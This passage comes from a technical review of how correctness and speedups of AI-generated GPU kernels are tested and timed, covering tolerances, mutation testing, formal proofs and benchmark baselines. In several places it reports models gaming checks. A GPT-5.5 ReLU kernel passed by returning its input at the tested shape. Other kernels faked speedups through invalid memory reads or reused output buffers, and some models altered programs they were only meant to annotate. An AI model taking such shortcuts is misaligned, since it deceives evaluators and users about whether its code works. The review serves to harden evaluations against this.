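An evaluator can set a tolerance by measuring the errors of correct kernels instead of deriving it. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, then set the tolerance for each operation and number format to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For an attention kernel in fp16, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023. Detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% across 2,467 runs of kernels with planted bugs, but the number of correct runs rejected also rose, from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

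A false rejection rate of 1.1% would be acceptable, but Sarkar didn't check the tolerances on runs held back from the fitting. Shi applied the same procedure to three kernel libraries and found that it rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs. Some of these rejections may come from comparing with PyTorch at low precision, but variants of the procedure, including one that compared with fp64, still rejected between 23% and 54%.

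The recipe fails because the rounding error of a correct kernel depends heavily on the input. Normalisation kernels divide by a statistic of each row, so a tiny statistic magnifies the rounding errors in its row. For one such kernel in bf16, Shi found that correct implementations need a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on these difficult rows. A fixed tolerance is therefore either too strict for the difficult rows or too loose for the normally distributed inputs. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances for the Liger kernels. When at most 1% of correct runs in any group of inputs were allowed to fail, the best caught 31 of 53 planted faults, compared with 50 for numoracle.

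Developers tend to loosen tests in response to false rejections. Shi estimates that loosened tolerances outnumber tightened ones by about 2.5 to 1 in the histories of 11 kernel libraries. One of Liger's tests allows an absolute error of 10,000.

### Other shapes and data types

Testing at several shapes catches faults in how a kernel handles the end of a row or block. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs on 26 small kernels, 10 of them with planted bugs, running each kernel eight times per method. Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 exposed the bug in 51 of the 80 runs of faulty kernels, while lengths of 1, 3 and 7 exposed it in 62. Neither set of lengths caused a correct kernel to be rejected. Two of the faulty kernels were softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. The longer rows never exposed their bugs, but the short rows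 exposed one in 100% of runs and the other in 62%.

Tests should use short rows alongside ordinary ones. One attention kernel in the study omits a division by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, and the omission has little effect on the output when D is small. Short shapes alone exposed this bug in 25% of runs, and a mix of short and regular shapes exposed it in 50%.

A shape test requires a few more runs, plus a recompilation if the kernel fixes its sizes at compile time. It wrongly rejects a kernel whose contract specifies a single shape. Zhang and colleagues leave shapes unchanged in KernelBench-Verified for this reason, since they regard loop bounds fixed at compile time and memory reads aligned to a known size as legitimate optimisations. As Du and colleagues point out, this means the KernelBench-Verified test can't detect faults in leftover partial blocks, no matter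 how many other input values it tries.

The same reasoning applies to data types. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 838 published CUDA kernels, of which 548 passed a test with five random fp32 inputs. Under more varied tests, 136 of these failed in fp32, and another 362 failed only on fp16 or bf16 inputs. All but three of the 362 didn't run on 16-bit inputs, and in most cases there is no sign that anyone had promised they would. A 16-bit test is therefore useful if the contract lists those formats, but otherwise it will reject many kernels for not supporting formats they weren't required to support.

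### Other values

KernelBench-Verified tests each kernel on four versions of the standard input, which the model that wrote the kernel never sees. Zhang and colleagues leave the first version unchanged and multiply the others by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel must pass all four, but they time it only on the original values.

A ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 shows why the negative values matter. The benchmark draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. The kernel returned any input of the tested shape unchanged, which gave a 374× speedup. Multiplying the input by −1 exposes the shortcut. A test at another shape would probably have missed it, because the kernel takes the shortcut only at the tested shape.

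Three more correctness runs per kernel take little compute. They lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 on single operations, but by only 3% on short sequences of operations when measured against a realistic baseline.

Scaling inputs by 3 doesn't expose some faults. The softmax candidate that doesn't subtract the row maximum fails once an entry reaches 89, but tripling inputs between 0 and 1 gives at most 3. One of Shah and Shrestha's checks includes values of a million, which would expose this fault. That check did expose a normalisation kernel that returned NaN for finite inputs of that size.

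Harsher values also raise the risk of rejecting correct kernels. Du and colleagues summed 4,096 terms of mixed sign and found that multiplying the inputs by more than 300 made a correct kernel's error exceed KernelBench's original tolerance. The terms largely cancel, so the result and its tolerance stay small while the rounding error grows. Inputs that all have the same sign can be much larger, because the result and its tolerance grow with them.

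They also rebuilt a test generator from Sarkar's description, using inputs whose magnitudes spanned six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. This shows a real risk with such inputs, but it is doubtful as a criticism of Sarkar, whose tool by default draws values uniformly between −10 and 10. Tests should also include ordinary inputs alongside unusual ones, since Du and colleagues found 90 planted faults that only dense random inputs exposed. When an input is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads from the wrong place often reads another zero, so the fault doesn't affect the result.

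### Running the kernel again

A deterministic kernel returns the same bytes each time it runs on the same input. The evaluator can check this with a few extra runs (Shah and Shrestha use five) and needs no reference or tolerance.

Differences between runs can reveal a race, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first, or a kernel that reads uninitialized memory. The company Wafer found a generated kernel that showed a speedup of 104.89× while reading invalid memory. Such a read returns whatever the memory contains, so two runs can disagree even if one of them passes the comparison with the reference. Overwriting spare memory between runs makes a disagreement more likely, because leftover data could otherwise be the same each time.

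Bitwise comparison is too strict for some correct kernels. Many of them let thousands of threads add to one shared total through atomic operations, which guarantee that no addition is lost but don't set the order. Since rounding depends on the order, the last digits change from run to run. Some of PyTorch's own operations behave this way. Unless the contract requires reproducible results, the evaluator should accept differences within the derived tolerance.

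Identical outputs don't rule out a race either. *LARK* describes a matrix product kernel that has no barrier between reading a block of shared memory and overwriting it. On a particular GPU, the threads may always finish reading before the overwrite, so the kernel can pass every test even though NVIDIA's specification doesn't guarantee this order.

### Twelve gates

Shah and Shrestha combine these ideas in the twelve checks, or gates, with which they audited the Dr. Kernel collection.

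| Subject | What the gates check |
|---|---|
| Values | Random and extreme inputs; new shapes; gradients |
| Order of operations | Reordered sums, within the derived tolerance; an input built to expose a bad summation order; identical bytes in five runs |
| Precision | Results in fp32, fp16 and bf16; an fp32 running total for fp16 inputs |
| Special values | Positions and signs of NaN and infinity; treatment of subnormals |
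| Resources | Output on the same device as the input; compiled kernel within the hardware's limits |

Two of the gates need more than outputs. The gradient check needs a kernel that supports training, and the hardware-limit check needs data from the compiler. Neither check applied to the audited collection.

It is essential that the gate for NaN and infinity compares their positions in the output with their positions in the reference output. In Sarkar's comparison of input strategies, extreme and non-finite values exposed the bugs in 99% of runs, but with these inputs the validator also rejected 94% of the runs of correct kernels. It counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference returned the same NaN.

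The gate for repeated runs also checks for aliasing, where two results share the same memory. One matrix product in the audit returned the same storage on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. Shah and Shrestha attribute its recorded speedup of 4.04× to this reuse. The evaluator can detect the fault by keeping the first result, calling the kernel on a different input and checking whether the first result has changed. This test is too strict if the contract lets a kernel reuse its output buffer.

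A related test compares the input before and after the run. Li and colleagues found a ReLU implementation that wrote its zeros into the input tensor. The standard inputs are never negative, so they stayed the same and the fault didn't show.

Low precision inside a kernel is harder to see, because the output may still be in fp32. Above 2,048, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 2 apart, so 2,049 rounds to 2,048. If a kernel adds 4,096 ones in fp16, one at a time, the total therefore never gets past 2,048. Shah and Shrestha's gate for the running total detects such a kernel only when it adds about 2,048 terms or more, so a test on short rows would miss it.

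A kernel may instead calculate in fp32 but pass its result through an fp16 variable. This causes relative errors of up to 0.0005, which is a twentieth of KernelBench's original tolerance but 16 times the derived tolerance for 4,096 terms.

The contract has to specify whether such savings are allowed. Zhang and colleagues treat TF32 multiplication as normal practice on current GPUs, but a user who needs full fp32 accuracy would call it an error. If the contract allows a less precise format, the evaluator can replace ε in the formula with that format's spacing.

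### What the extra runs cost

Li and colleagues measured how many of their 838 kernels failed under different sets of tests, and how much GPU time each set took. They planned up to 32 runs per kernel for every set except the five-draw test.

| Test inputs | Kernels failing in fp32 | Kernels failing only in 16 bits | GPU minutes per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random draws | 177 | not tested | 1.5 |
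| 32 random draws | 179 | not tested | 5.2 |
| 8 value distributions | 289 | not tested | 6.7 |
| Zeros, extremes and boundary elements | 309 | not tested | 6.9 |
| fp16 and bf16 inputs | not tested | 682 | 1.4 |
| Mixed suite in a fixed order | 313 | 379 | 4.7 |
| Mixed suite guided by the source code | 297 | 395 | 3.5 |

Raising the number of random draws from 5 to 32 more than tripled the GPU time and found only two more failures. Using the same number of runs to test different values found more than a hundred more. The mixed suites used less GPU time than 32 random draws because time is counted only until a kernel's first failure, and most kernels failed at least one test.

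The guided suite reads the candidate's source code and first runs tests that have exposed failures in similar code. It needed about a quarter less testing, but for each of 16 kernels that had passed the five draws, it recorded only a 16-bit failure while the fixed suite recorded an fp32 failure. Early stopping limited which failures each suite could record, so this doesn't show that the guided suite would miss the fp32 failures under a contract that covers only fp32.

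Not every fp32 failure in the table is a bug. One normalisation kernel prevents division by zero by adding a tiny constant before it divides, which the reference doesn't do. As a result, the two return infinities in different places on extremely small inputs. The kernel's behaviour is arguably better, but it would violate a strict replacement contract.

### Testing the test

An evaluator can check how well a test works by running it on kernels known to be wrong and on correct ones. Without the correct kernels, a test that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

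Sarkar's small study compared each of 24 kernels with an fp64 reference over 30 varied inputs in each of two number formats. The test rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all fifteen correct ones. Sarkar then added one more pair of kernels and got the same verdicts on five GPU models.

Li and colleagues adapted the enlarged set of ten faulty and sixteen correct kernels to eleven tests. Every test caught all ten bugs, so the bugs did little to show which test is best. Even five random draws at a tolerance of 0.01 were enough, although Sarkar had chosen the bugs to show what a simple test misses. The correct kernels were more useful for comparing the tests. Most tests accepted all sixteen, but two that used extreme values each rejected seven.

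Shah and Shrestha wrote nineteen deliberately broken kernels, each with one trick. Some return their input, repeat a stored answer or turn an infinity into an ordinary number. Others work for only one shape or silently move data to another device. An automatic test confirms that the verifier rejects all nineteen and accepts the correct reference. This test can catch programming mistakes in the verifier's gates, but it can't reveal tricks that Shah and Shrestha didn't think of, because they came up with both the tricks and the gates.

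They also ran ten of the gates on seven kernels of their own, and all seven passed. This control is weaker than it looks because they had calibrated the thresholds on six of the seven, and the shape gate applied to only one. The shape gate did find a missing input-size check in one of their kernels, which they then fixed.

Mutation testing leaves less to the author's choice. A program generates mutants of a correct kernel, each with one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a barrier, and the evaluator counts how many the test rejects. However, some changes don't affect the result, so the test is not wrong to accept those mutants.

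This uncertainty is large in *KernelMutate*. Li and colleagues made 1,646 mutants from 90 CUDA kernels and had to exclude 571, mostly because the unmodified kernel failed its own comparison. Testing the remaining 1,075 with five random draws at a tolerance of 0.01 caught 539. Further searching showed that 77 of the survivors behaved differently from the original and nine could not differ from it, while 450 remained undecided. The test missed 12.5% of the mutants known to be faulty. If all 450 undecided mutants were also faulty, it would have missed 49%.

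Du and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a mutant only if they had found an input on which it fails and the correct kernel passes. This left 7,384 of the 10,303 mutants of kernels for KernelBench's first two levels. The original KernelBench test missed 16.9% of these, and the share it missed varied widely by kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 8.7% |
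| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | A different choice between tied values | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Bounds check deleted | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Barrier removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | Result stored through fp16 | 78.6% |

The total of 16.9% depends on how many mutants of each kind the rules happened to produce. Nearly half were arithmetic faults, which are the easiest to catch, and fewer than 4% were precision faults. About two thirds of the precision faults came from a single rule that stores a result through fp16, which is a fault only if the contract requires fp32 accuracy. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the total, because they show an evaluator where to add tests.

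On the same data, KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the original test. Its hidden inputs added 4.0 points, and tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 added 4.5. Du and colleagues did still better with fewer runs by using the mutants to choose two inputs per task. These inputs caught 94.8% of faults that had not been used to choose them, while KernelBench's five random inputs caught 82.9% of the same faults.

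The whole campaign took about 30 GPU-hours. Du and colleagues kept the time down by compiling each mutant in 84 milliseconds instead of the usual 200 seconds.

### What a proof covers

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) presents DIRIGO, a tool that checks whether one element of a kernel's output is right for all inputs. An ordinary test instead checks every element for one input. In a public collection of 6,988 AI-written CUDA kernels that had passed ordinary tests, DIRIGO found 600 with bugs. It found 97.3% of those bugs within two minutes. The method suits faults that appear only with rare combinations of input values. It doesn't prove a kernel correct unless it checks every element of the output.

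*LARK* aims at a complete proof. Its theorem says that, for every input of the declared shape, the kernel finishes without a fault, no two threads conflict over memory, and the output equals that of the PyTorch module. Language models write most of the argument, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepts or rejects it. The work goes as follows:

1. A fixed translator turns the kernel's text into a mathematical description. It uses definitions of each GPU operation that people reviewed beforehand and compared with real hardware.
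2. The tool generates the claim that the kernel has no races, and Lean checks its proof. If a generated proof fails, a language model tries to repair it.
3. A language model groups the individual operations into larger segments and proves that the grouping changes nothing.
4. A language model proves, segment by segment, that the result equals the PyTorch module's.

A mistake by the model in these proofs costs time but can't produce a false theorem, because Lean rejects the faulty step.

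The success rate depends strongly on the model and the kernel. On twelve single operations written in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, GLM 5.3 completed ten proofs, while two weaker models completed only the three simplest. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels in the study correct, including an attention kernel. GLM 5.3 read an average of about 315 million tokens per PTX kernel it proved. That takes far more computation than a few minutes of testing, although a finished proof only has to be redone if the kernel changes.

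The team also planted single faults in kernels it had already proved correct, and the tool rejected all 42 faulty versions. The team then tried ten production kernels and proved nine correct. The tenth, a softmax from the project llm.c, contains a race: one thread reads a value while another is writing it. The kernel discards that value, so its output is always right and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. For a user who cares only about results, this is a false rejection. The nine proofs apply to slightly adapted versions of the kernels. Most of the ten needed changes that altered the code's meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

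Other proof tools cover less, at least according to *LARK*'s comparison with its rivals. In ProofWright, language models add annotations to CUDA code, and an existing verifier uses them to prove memory and thread safety. ProofWright proves that the output is correct only for element-wise kernels in which each thread computes one value, and people have to prepare the code and check the annotations by hand. Volta compares a PTX kernel with a reference kernel that is also in PTX, so somebody has to trust that low-level code. In its evaluation, Volta checked only the first pair of thread blocks, which is enough only if all the others behave the same way.

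### What remains assumed

*LARK*'s theorem is about exact real numbers, not floating-point numbers. In the softmax example, leaving out the subtraction of the row maximum makes no mathematical difference, because the factor exp(−m) cancels between numerator and denominator. *LARK*'s method could therefore prove the first candidate correct in exact arithmetic, even though the candidate's exponential can overflow on a real GPU. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover errors from keeping a running total in fp16. *LARK* leaves rounding and overflow to a separate numerical test, which has all the problems of choosing inputs and tolerances described above.

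The proof also assumes that the mathematical description matches what the compiler and the chip do. It doesn't detect writes beyond the memory the surrounding program allocated, because the description treats memory as unlimited. The tool rejects kernels that use bf16, 8-bit formats, atomic operations or asynchronous copies, which excludes many kernels tuned for recent GPUs. A proof of correctness doesn't measure speed, so the evaluator still has to time the kernel.

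The argument for the extra work of a proof is that no finite set of tests can rule out a fault that appears only on an untested input. Martínez and Sorensen's softmax with hidden trigger values has such a fault by design, and the matrix product without its barrier has one by accident. A model that learns from test results may also get better at passing the tests without getting better at writing correct kernels. A proof prevents this because the kernel must also be correct on inputs that nobody tried.

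The usual objection is that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. *LARK* cites audits of Lean benchmarks that found missing conditions, simplified problems and theorems that were true for trivial reasons, as well as models that changed programs they were only supposed to annotate. To guard against this, the tool finalizes the statement before anyone supplies a kernel and proves that the statement's conditions can be met. But a language model translates the PyTorch module into mathematics, and no proof covers that translation. The developers instead test the translation against the module.

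Even with a perfect translation, a proof can't make up for a flawed task. For the three KernelBench tasks whose answer is always zero, a proof would confirm that GPT-5.5's kernels, which write only zeros, are correct.

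## Measuring a speedup with a clock alone

A speedup compares two measured running times, and each varies slightly from run to run. In the softmax example, an error of 3 microseconds on a 67-microsecond kernel shifts the speedup by more than 4%. Careful timing removes most of the errors that favour one side of the comparison. Timing the baseline against itself then shows how much random error is left.

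### The procedure, and the error each step prevents

1. Run the candidate and the baseline several times without timing them. The first runs include one-off work, such as compiling a Triton kernel or allocating memory.
2. Make a new copy of the input for every timed run. Some kernels overwrite their input, and their later runs would otherwise work on different data.
3. Give the candidate and the baseline identical values. A GPU draws less power on zeros than on random bits, and a GPU at its power limit runs faster when the data needs less power.
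4. Clear the L2 cache by writing to a buffer larger than the cache. Otherwise a run can read data that the previous run left there, and a small input may never have to come from main memory.
5. Wait for the GPU to empty its queue, then start the clock. Otherwise the measured time includes earlier work, such as clearing the cache.
6. Launch the kernel and wait for the GPU again before reading the clock. Without this second wait, the clock can stop before the kernel has finished.
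7. Lock the GPU's clock frequency, or alternate between candidate and baseline where the machine doesn't allow locking. Otherwise a change in frequency can look like a speedup.
8. Repeat the measurement and report the ratio of the medians with an interval. If one run in 100 takes 20 times as long as the others, the mean rises by 19% and the median doesn't move.

Harnesses differ in how they carry out these steps. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 tasks with a strict timing routine. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents that optimise kernels, uses a lighter routine. Gallego built a harness for Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs.

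| Harness | Warm-up runs | Timed runs | Handling of leftover data | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOL-ExecBench* | 10 | 3 trials of 50 | Zeroes a 256 MB buffer before each run | Mean |
| *Ask, Don't Equip* | 20 | 3 trials of 40 | Flushes a 32 MB buffer before each run | Median of all 120 |
| Gallego's Metal harness | 3 | 3 repetitions of 10 | New buffers for each repetition | Median of the three medians |

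*Ask, Don't Equip* uses a 32 MB buffer to clear the cache between runs, but the cache on its H200 GPUs is 50 MB, so some data can survive from one run to the next. All implementations are timed the same way, which limits the error in the ratio of their times.

Starting a timing run with an empty cache is a convention. In a neural network, the previous operation has often just written the kernel's input, so part of that input may still be in the cache. The contract should therefore specify the cache's starting state.

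Warm-up lengths vary even more. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), which compares a university lab's matrix kernels with cuBLAS, used 500 warm-up runs, while Zhang and colleagues used 3. A few runs are enough to finish compilation, but a long warm-up also brings the chip to the temperature and frequency it reaches during sustained work.

### What each clock includes

An evaluator can measure time with the CPU's clock or with GPU events. The CPU's clock covers everything between two points in the program: the Python code, the launch, any copying between CPU and GPU memory, the kernel itself and the final wait for the GPU to finish. Events cover the time between two markers in the GPU's queue. That includes copies in the same queue, as well as idle time if the GPU reaches the first marker while the CPU is still preparing the launch.

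For a short kernel, the wait can be a large part of the result. The blog post *whats actually inside your gpu kernel benchmark number* (2026) gives GPU times for several ways of launching a kernel. An ordinary launch from Python took about 38.4 microseconds, while replaying a launch prepared in advance, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, took about 21.4. CPU work still made up 22% of the measured time in the optimised version.

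A candidate that changed only the launch method would therefore show a speedup of 1.8. A service that calls the kernel from Python would save those 17 microseconds, but one that already runs its whole model as a CUDA graph would save nothing.

Launch overhead can bias a speedup in either direction. Suppose the softmax input had 64 rows instead of 4,096 and all running times shrank in proportion. The fused kernel would take about 1 microsecond and the five-kernel version about 4. If every launch added 5 microseconds, the measured times would be about 6 and 29, and a speedup of 4 would look like 4.8. If the baseline were instead a single kernel that takes 2 microseconds, the measured times would be 6 and 7, and a speedup of 2 would look like 1.2.

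Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged KernelBench's short tasks for this reason. *Ask, Don't Equip* keeps its short test cases but warns that their ratios overstate the gain in the kernel itself. Gallego avoids the problem by reading the GPU's start and end times, which leave out the CPU's preparation. When both clocks are available, reporting both is useful because a large difference between them points to launch overhead.

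### Clock frequency and drift

A GPU changes its clock frequency during a run, depending on load, temperature and power. Lin and colleagues lock their B200 GPUs at 1,500 MHz with an NVIDIA command-line tool. Locking usually requires administrator rights, so evaluators who can't use a profiler often can't lock the frequency either. Locking also changes what the benchmark measures, because it applies to the arithmetic units and not to main memory. A low setting therefore slows kernels limited by arithmetic more than kernels limited by memory traffic.

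Even a harness designed for careful timing can change the GPU's clock frequency. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own timing loop, which waited for the GPU to finish and then left it idle between runs. The idle GPU lowered its frequency, the next run was slow, and the team retracted a speedup that was real. They now advise against hand-written timing loops.

If the GPU's clock speed isn't locked, the order of the runs matters. Suppose the candidate and baseline both need 100 microseconds, but each run takes 1 microsecond longer than the last as the GPU heats up. Ten runs of the candidate followed by ten of the baseline average 104.5 and 114.5 microseconds, so the candidate appears about 10% faster. In ABBA order (candidate, baseline, baseline, candidate), the times are 100, 101, 102 and 103, so each side totals 203 and the drift cancels.

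*GPU Forecasters* (2026), which uses language models to predict running times, takes most of the precautions above. It waits for the GPU before and after every call and makes a fresh copy of the input each time. But it always times the candidate first and the reference second, so a steady drift would favour the same one in every comparison.

Alternation also makes it easy to calculate a confidence interval for the median speedup. The evaluator can run ten blocks, each with candidate and baseline in alternating order, and calculate one speedup per block. If the blocks are independent, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest speedup contains the true median about 98% of the time.

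Some tools automatically print an interval for the measured time. An example in Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* lists a kernel as 1.96× faster than the reference on a small input. The kernel's time has a 95% interval of 0.448 to 0.534 ms, and the reference time is 0.962 ms. If the reference times were exact, the speedup would be between 1.80 and 2.15 on the small input and between 1.70 and 1.74 on a large one.

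### Timing the baseline against itself

An interval from one session can be too narrow because it leaves out variation between sessions. The evaluator can measure the noise directly by giving the harness two copies of the baseline and treating one as the candidate, so that the true speedup is exactly 1. If repeated comparisons give results between 0.97 and 1.03, the evaluator shouldn't report a candidate's 1.02 as a speedup.

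For *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues made this a condition for reporting any speedup. They run two instances of the reference 10 times each to warm up, then time them in three batches of 20 runs per instance, reversing the order from one batch to the next. The evaluation reports a speedup only if the comparison meets these limits:

- For each instance, the standard deviation of its 60 times is at most 5% of their mean.
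- Within each batch, the median changes by at most 5% between odd and even runs, and between the first and last ten.
- A 95% interval for the ratio of the two instances contains 1 and is no wider than 0.1.

Of 577 records, 394 failed and lost their speedups. The GPU was in a shared machine with unlocked clocks, and short tasks fared worst.

| Running time of the reference | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
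| Under 0.5 ms | 63 of 362 | 17% |
| 0.5 to 2 ms | 22 of 44 | 50% |
| 2 to 10 ms | 64 of 105 | 61% |
| 10 ms or more | 34 of 66 | 52% |

Most of the failures, 285, came from the first limit. The third limit caused another 82, and it is stricter than "95%" suggests. Its interval comes from resampling only three batches, which returns the whole range of possible ratios. That range excludes 1 whenever one instance is faster in all three batches, which happens a quarter of the time for two identical instances with independent noise. The 82 failures are 28% of the 292 records that didn't fail on variation, so chance alone could explain nearly all of them. Li and colleagues note that three batches can't guarantee 95% coverage. With the ten-block interval described above, identical instances would fail only about 2% of the time.

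Gallego measured the noise by timing four unmodified kernels eight times each with the full procedure. For three of them, the score varied by 0.1% to 0.6%. The fourth, a number-theoretic transform that finishes within about a millisecond and whose data fit in the cache, varied by about 10%. Gallego counts a speedup of 1.05 or more as a win. That 5% margin is far above the noise for the first three kernels but well within it for the fourth. No result on the fourth kernel happened to fall in the doubtful range, since one model reached 1.40 and the other two stayed at 1.00.

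It is therefore better to set each task's threshold from that task's own noise. *OptiML* (2026), a system that searches for faster CUDA code, also discards improvements below a minimum size so that small differences don't mislead the search.

### Busy machines and other machines

Another program on the same GPU can disturb the timing even when the GPU looks nearly idle. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a language model on the speedups of its own CUDA code, reports much higher variance on shared GPUs, even when the other programs use little memory and compute. Its harness reserves a GPU for each evaluation and measures a candidate for 30 minutes. It then splits the results into seven groups and discards the evaluation if the variance between the group averages exceeds 0.005. For a speedup near 1, that still permits a standard deviation of about 7% among the group averages.

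Absurdly large speedups occasionally got through anyway, so the harness repeats suspicious measurements on a second GPU of the same type and accepts them only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This check works for a false speedup of 3x, but a false speedup of 1.08x would pass even if the second GPU showed no gain. The whole routine is also slow, taking 30 minutes per candidate, or 500 GPU-hours for a thousand.

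Many evaluations can run in parallel without distorting the timings if each has a GPU to itself. *Ask, Don't Equip* spread its tests over eight H200s in one machine, and the results were within 0.8% of those from a control that used one GPU at a time.

Differences between laboratories are larger. Li and colleagues compared 132 published speedups with their own measurements of the same kernels. The median speedup was 1.28 as published and 1.09 on their machine, and the typical kernel reached 93.5% of its published speedup. The hardware, software versions and sometimes the inputs differed, so they don't call the published figures exaggerated. A user with different hardware can also get a different speedup, so a reported speedup should include the GPU model and software versions, and both running times should come from the same machine.

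### The winner of a search looks faster than it is

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates that are all as fast as the baseline, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. If the errors are normally distributed, the most favorable of the 100 errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the best candidate looks about 5% faster than the baseline. With 10 candidates this false gain is about 3%, and with 1,000 it is about 6.5%.

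Timing the winner again on fresh runs removes this bias, because the new timing was not used to choose the winner. The evaluator has to discard the old timing rather than average it with the new one. If a second round picks the best of five finalists, the evaluator has to time that round's winner again.

The candidates usually differ in speed, so part of the apparent gain is real. If their true speeds also vary by 2%, the best of 100 looks about 7% faster, and about half of that gain is real.

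Early in a search, timing noise hardly matters when the candidates' run times differ widely. In *KernelBrain* (2026), a system that screens all candidates quickly and measures the survivors more, the slowest attention kernel took 30.9 times as long as the fastest, but for softmax the factor was only about 1.3. As a search converges, the remaining candidates become more alike, and noise has more effect on their ranking.

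A search loop can also get stuck on a lucky timing. If it stores the time of its current best kernel and never measures that kernel again, a new candidate that is really 2% faster will lose if the stored time was 4% too low. Timing the current best next to each new candidate prevents this, but takes about twice as many runs.

### Choosing the baseline

A careful measurement is of little use if the baseline is needlessly slow. The reference defines the correct output and is usually written to be easy to read. Lin and colleagues therefore use a separate, faster baseline, which agents produced by optimising the PyTorch reference, and they may replace it when a faster one appears. They found that a generated kernel's speedup over the reference alone had almost no correlation (r = 0.10) with how close the kernel came to the speed-of-light bound, the shortest time the hardware allows.

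PyTorch offers more than one baseline. By default it runs in eager mode, launching a separate kernel for each operation. Its compiler, torch.compile, can fuse operations first. One KernelBench task writes the GELU activation as a formula with seven separate steps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fused them into one kernel and reached a speedup of 8.5 over eager mode. But torch.compile is built to do the same fusion, so a user who already compiles the model would probably gain much less.

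Zhang and colleagues chose eager mode as the baseline because the original benchmark uses it and torch.compile fails on some models. Agarwal and colleagues use a stricter baseline. They take the fastest of eager mode, torch.compile, and stored timings of compiled code from the same hardware, and divide that time by the candidate's. Picking the fastest of three noisy timings makes the baseline look about 1.7% too fast with 2% noise, which lowers the claimed speedup.

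The quality of the existing code also limits the possible speedup. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on AMD GPUs. The same agent averaged a speedup of 9.04× on mostly simple kernels, 2.75× on Triton kernels (many already tuned), and 1.20× on a production library. The tasks also differ, so the baseline isn't the only cause, but a 1.2× speedup over a tuned library can be harder to achieve than a 9× speedup over a simple kernel.

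### How TF32 turned 1.43 into 0.88

Zhang and colleagues found another reason that the default baseline in KernelBench is slow. PyTorch leaves TF32 mode off for matrix products by default, so they run in full fp32 on an NVIDIA GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which process numbers one at a time. TF32 is less precise but up to 8 times as fast, and it uses the GPU's Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. A candidate that turns on TF32 with one setting and calls cuBLAS can therefore beat PyTorch by a wide margin without containing a better kernel.

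Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on in the PyTorch baseline and added the hidden input tests described earlier. For each task, they took the speedup of the fastest correct kernel from five attempts, then calculated the geometric mean across tasks. The mean for GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times.

| Tasks | Original protocol | With TF32 baseline and hidden tests | Part of the fall due to the baseline |
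|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 1.37 | 0.90 | about 62% |
| Level 2, short sequences | 1.67 | 0.85 | about 95% |
| All three levels | 1.43 | 0.88 | roughly 75% to 85% |

The last column compares the two changes on a logarithmic scale because their effects multiply. Its bottom row weights each level by its number of tasks and allows for any split on Level 3. The baseline matters most on Level 2, where many tasks contain a large matrix product. Across the benchmark, changing the baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of 250 tasks.

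The old figure of 1.43 is clearly too high for anyone who would use TF32 anyway. But 0.88 may be too low, because the candidates and the baseline may not have run at the same precision. One Level 2 task has a matrix product followed by four quick steps. GPT-5.5 fused the quick steps and left the product to cuBLAS, and the result scored 0.21. Zhang and colleagues explain that the product takes most of the running time, so fusion can save little. They estimate that the baseline took about 0.95 ms, so a score of 0.21 means the candidate took about 4.5 ms. A lack of savings can't account for the extra 3.6 ms. More likely, the candidate's matrix product ran in full fp32 while the baseline's ran in TF32. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalises models that leave work to cuBLAS, and say this is intended.

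Their control experiment fits this explanation. They asked the models for kernels in bf16, a format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. The kernel for the same task then scored 1.70, and GPT-5.5's average on Level 2 was 1.63. Fewer of its kernels were correct (84.5% instead of 99%), and the average leaves out the failures, so the two figures cover slightly different tasks. Still, the result makes it hard to treat 0.85 as a plain measure of how well the model optimises.

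The evaluator should run the baseline and the candidate at the same precision. If the contract allows TF32, the evaluator should turn it on for both.

### What an average hides

An arithmetic mean of speedups can depend heavily on one or two kernels. In tests by Younesian and colleagues, the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean speedup of 1.96 on Triton kernels, but the median was 1.05 and 90% of the kernels had speedups of about 1.31 or less. The top two speedups must have totaled about 15 or more.

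The geometric mean is less sensitive to a single bad result, and it treats a speedup of 2 and a slowdown to half speed as cancelling out. The false speedup of 374 on the ReLU task still raises the geometric mean over 100 tasks by 6%.

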